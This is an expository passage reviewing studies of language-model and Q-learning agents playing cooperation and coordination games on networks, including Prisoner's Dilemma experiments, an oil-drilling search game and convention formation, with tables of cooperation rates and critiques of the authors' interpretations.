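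In an early test of language models as players on a fixed network, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiment by Rand and colleagues with eight agents in place of people (*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*). They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. They prompted each model to pretend to be human and gave it its neighbours' choices and points after every round. With two neighbours and a benefit of six times the cost, GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours were reshuffled than on the fixed ring, whereas people had cooperated more on the fixed ring. GPT-3.5 never established stable cooperation on the ring and tended to switch its move every other round.

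Han and colleagues also ran 15-round games with 25 agents, varying the number of neighbours and the benefit of cooperating. GPT-3.5 agents cooperated about half the time in every setting. GPT-4 agents cooperated often when each had two neighbours and the benefit-to-cost ratio was above two, but much less on denser networks. Each setting had only five runs.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues on the same lattice and the same network with unequal degrees. Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so it was used for the rest of the study. The table compares average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

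| Network | Neighbours | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | fixed | 0.37 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| Unequal degrees | fixed | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.31 (0.15) |
| Lattice | reshuffled | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.24 (0.05) |
| Unequal degrees | reshuffled | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.09) |

The averages look similar, and so does the early fall in cooperation before it levels off. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the model for matching the human average on the lattice.

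Agents and humans differed more clearly in how much cooperation varied between individuals. If every agent on the fixed lattice had cooperated independently with probability 0.29 in each of 51 rounds, chance alone would have given a standard deviation of about 0.06. The agents' standard deviation was barely higher, at 0.07, while the human one was more than twice as large. The agents therefore behaved almost like copies of one player, whereas some people cooperated far more than others. The agents came close to the human spread only on the fixed network with unequal degrees, probably because their positions differed there. They also responded differently from humans to their neighbours' cooperation.

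Making 20% of the agents choose at random brought round-to-round changes on the fixed networks closer to those seen with human players, but did not correct how the other agents responded to their neighbours.

### Personalities and hubs

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, started each of 50 agents with a prompt describing one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. All the agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. They played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and could choose a different move for each neighbour. The prompt included the neighbourhood's past level of cooperation but no suggestion to copy anyone.

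| Network of 50 agents | Linked pairs among neighbours | Average distance | Cooperation over 20 rounds | Cooperation over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, degree 4 | 9% | 3.04 | 0.478 | 0.521 |
| Ring with 10% of links rewired | 34% | 3.64 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Ring with 50% of links rewired | 14% | 2.97 | 0.367 | 0.444 |
| Scale-free | 26% | 2.50 | 0.420 | 0.469 |

Qiu concludes that tightly clustered neighbourhoods protect cooperation and that long-range shortcuts expose it to exploitation. The network properties in the table do not fit this explanation well. The regular network had the highest cooperation but the least clustering, so it resembles a random regular graph more than a lattice. The ring with 10% rewiring had the most clustering and the longest distances, yet cooperated less. Qiu reports that the ranking held across random seeds, in populations of up to 300 and with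 two other models, so the difference may be real even though its cause is unclear. The study did not include a complete graph.

The hubs had a larger effect. On the scale-free network, agents with randomly assigned personalities cooperated at a rate of 0.44. Giving the five best-connected agents a warm, sociable personality raised the rate to 0.68, and giving them a commanding, rational one lowered it to 0.28. Part of the change comes from the hubs' own moves, which make up much of the average because five hubs on such a network probably sit on about two in five of its links. The rest resembles the influence of hubs in Fermi models, but these agents had no information about the hubs' total payoffs. They responded to how their neighbours behaved, and cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25% when Qiu removed information about the neighbours' behaviour from the prompt.

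### Do language models copy success?

None of the cooperation studies above measured whether language models copy neighbours more often the further ahead those neighbours are. The closest test is *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), in which language models played Mason and Watts's oil-drilling game on the same eight networks. The 16 players were separate instances of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and each saw every point its neighbours had tried and how much that point had earned.

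He and colleagues counted a guess as copying if it was within three grid units of a neighbour's previous guess. They also calculated the correlation between how often individuals copied and how much they earned. For comparison, they ran two search programs that estimate the value of untried points from the player's own and its neighbours' results.

| Players | Guesses counted as copying | Correlation of copying with payoff | Average distance between players at the end |
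|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 | 2–3 |
| Language model, random first guess | 86% | 0.42 | 2–3 |
| Search programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 2–3 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | 10 |

On these figures, the language model copied more than people did, but its copying was less closely related to success. The default model's low correlation suggests that it behaved more like a Fermi player with β near zero.

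However, the measure cannot establish this. The search programs have no rule for copying, but they scored about as high as the language model because they were drawn to the same promising areas. Once a group has gathered around one point, a player that stays there also counts as copying. The 77% is therefore better read as a measure of how closely the agents moved together. To estimate β for these agents, researchers would have to compare how they respond to neighbours with larger and smaller leads, as Traulsen and colleagues did with people.

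With the default prompt, the agents' first guess was the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. Sixteen agents therefore explored only one point in the first round and learned nothing new from their neighbours' results. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told them to pick their first point at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100.

The choice of network mattered much less. Groups with the random start earned about 1.4 points less for each additional step in the average distance between players, which amounts to 2.3 points between the two most different networks. With the default start, He and colleagues found no significant effect. For people, the corresponding estimate was 4.7 points per step, although on different maps. Even with the random start, the agents soon gathered in one area, after which the speed of information made little difference. By the last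 round, the network had no detectable effect on payoffs. Every player had three neighbours, so the study did not test the effect of mean degree.

### Agreement without payoff comparison

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) uses the same eight networks to study how agents settle on a shared convention. In each round, two linked agents choose one of ten letters. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The 16 agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert analysed 432 runs of 1,600 rounds.

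A longer memory slowed groups down on some networks and sped them up on others. On the four networks with short paths and little clustering, groups with a memory of two settled after about 419 rounds, and groups with a memory of ten after 615. On the four networks with more clustering or longer paths, a longer memory cut the time from 926 rounds to 190. Each round involves only two of the 16 agents, so each agent makes about 24 choices in 190 rounds.

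Groups could settle quickly without everyone agreeing. Clustered groups kept more letters in use because each neighbourhood reinforced its own choice. Neighbours still matched most of the time, as they do under random copying on a ring. Longer memory also left more letters in use on both kinds of network. Agents that linked two neighbourhoods did worst because they received conflicting signals, and a longer memory made those conflicts last longer.

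The agents' choices do not look like payoff-based copying, and they could not have compared payoffs with others because the prompt showed them only their own score and their recent partners' letters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested two rules against the data. In the one that fitted better, an agent estimates from memory which letter its partner is likely to choose and then, with some noise, picks the best response. This is close to Blume's rule, except that the agent responds to remembered moves instead of present ones. In the other, an agent repeats whichever letter has given the best payoff. When GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 received 240 of the same histories, they chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time, so the pattern is probably not specific to one model.

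### Learning from one's own payoffs

Unlike Fermi players, reinforcement learners do not have to see a neighbour's payoff or strategy. They need only their own payoff and whatever they observe about their situation. In Q-learning, a common version, the player stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and updates it after each round:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[Π + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

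Here Π is the payoff the player has just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future payoffs count. The player usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally tries one at random.

In the lattice example, where a cooperator earning 5 is beside a defector earning 6, a Q-learner in the cooperator's place would not observe the defector's payoff. It would have to try defection to learn what defection earns, and would earn 9 the first time, an even stronger reason to defect. If its neighbours respond by defecting too, its payoff falls. A learner that gives weight to future payoffs can come to associate defection with that loss, but a Fermi player compares only current payoffs.

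Zheng and colleagues review studies in which this foresight matters. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Q-learners cooperated most when they gave weight to both past experience and future payoffs, and they sustained cooperation by playing win-stay, lose-shift. In a public goods game on a lattice, Q-learners who could see whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them needed a considerably smaller return on contributions than Fermi players to cooperate. Clusters still depend on the network. The review also describes a lattice study by Wang and co-authors in which local links helped cooperation only when players interacted and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods.

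Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, had 32 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with b/c = 5 on random graphs of varying density. Each agent trained its own neural network using a form of Q-learning. In every interaction, an agent met a random neighbour and saw only that neighbour's last move, which may have been against a different agent. Son and colleagues generated 100 graphs of each of three types and ran 100,000 rounds on each graph.

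On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 32 agents, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the link probability exceeded 0.2, which is a mean degree of about 6. Below that, some populations kept a good deal of cooperation. Random graphs therefore gave a different result from the complete graph only when agents had few neighbours. Scale-free graphs also moved toward defection as the number of links grew.

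Son and colleagues explain this by arguing that having more neighbours works like a lower γ, because an agent is less likely to face the same strategy next time. Cooperating with someone who retaliates is worthwhile only if future payoffs count for enough, which in their game means γ must be above c/b, or 0.2. The argument is an analogy, and they did not derive the density at which cooperation should fail. Mean degree has a similar effect on tit-for-tat among Fermi players, who also need longer games or a larger benefit when they have more neighbours.

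The rewired rings always had a mean degree of 4, so the average number of neighbours cannot explain the differences between them. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average distance between agents was above 3.5, and exceeded 90% in many runs when that distance was below 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster over short paths. The agents do not copy each other, but one that starts to defect lowers its neighbours' payoffs, and they can then learn to defect too. Rewiring also removes triangles and makes degrees unequal, so path length may not be the only cause.

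In a separate experiment, agents could choose a partner from the whole population. Mutual cooperation became common when agents saw only their partners' past moves. When agents saw a single past move, also showing them each partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. Son and colleagues argue that a defector then only has to learn to exploit one particular cooperator, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against several defectors. With five or ten past moves, cooperation rose back above 50% and no longer differed clearly from the level without identities.
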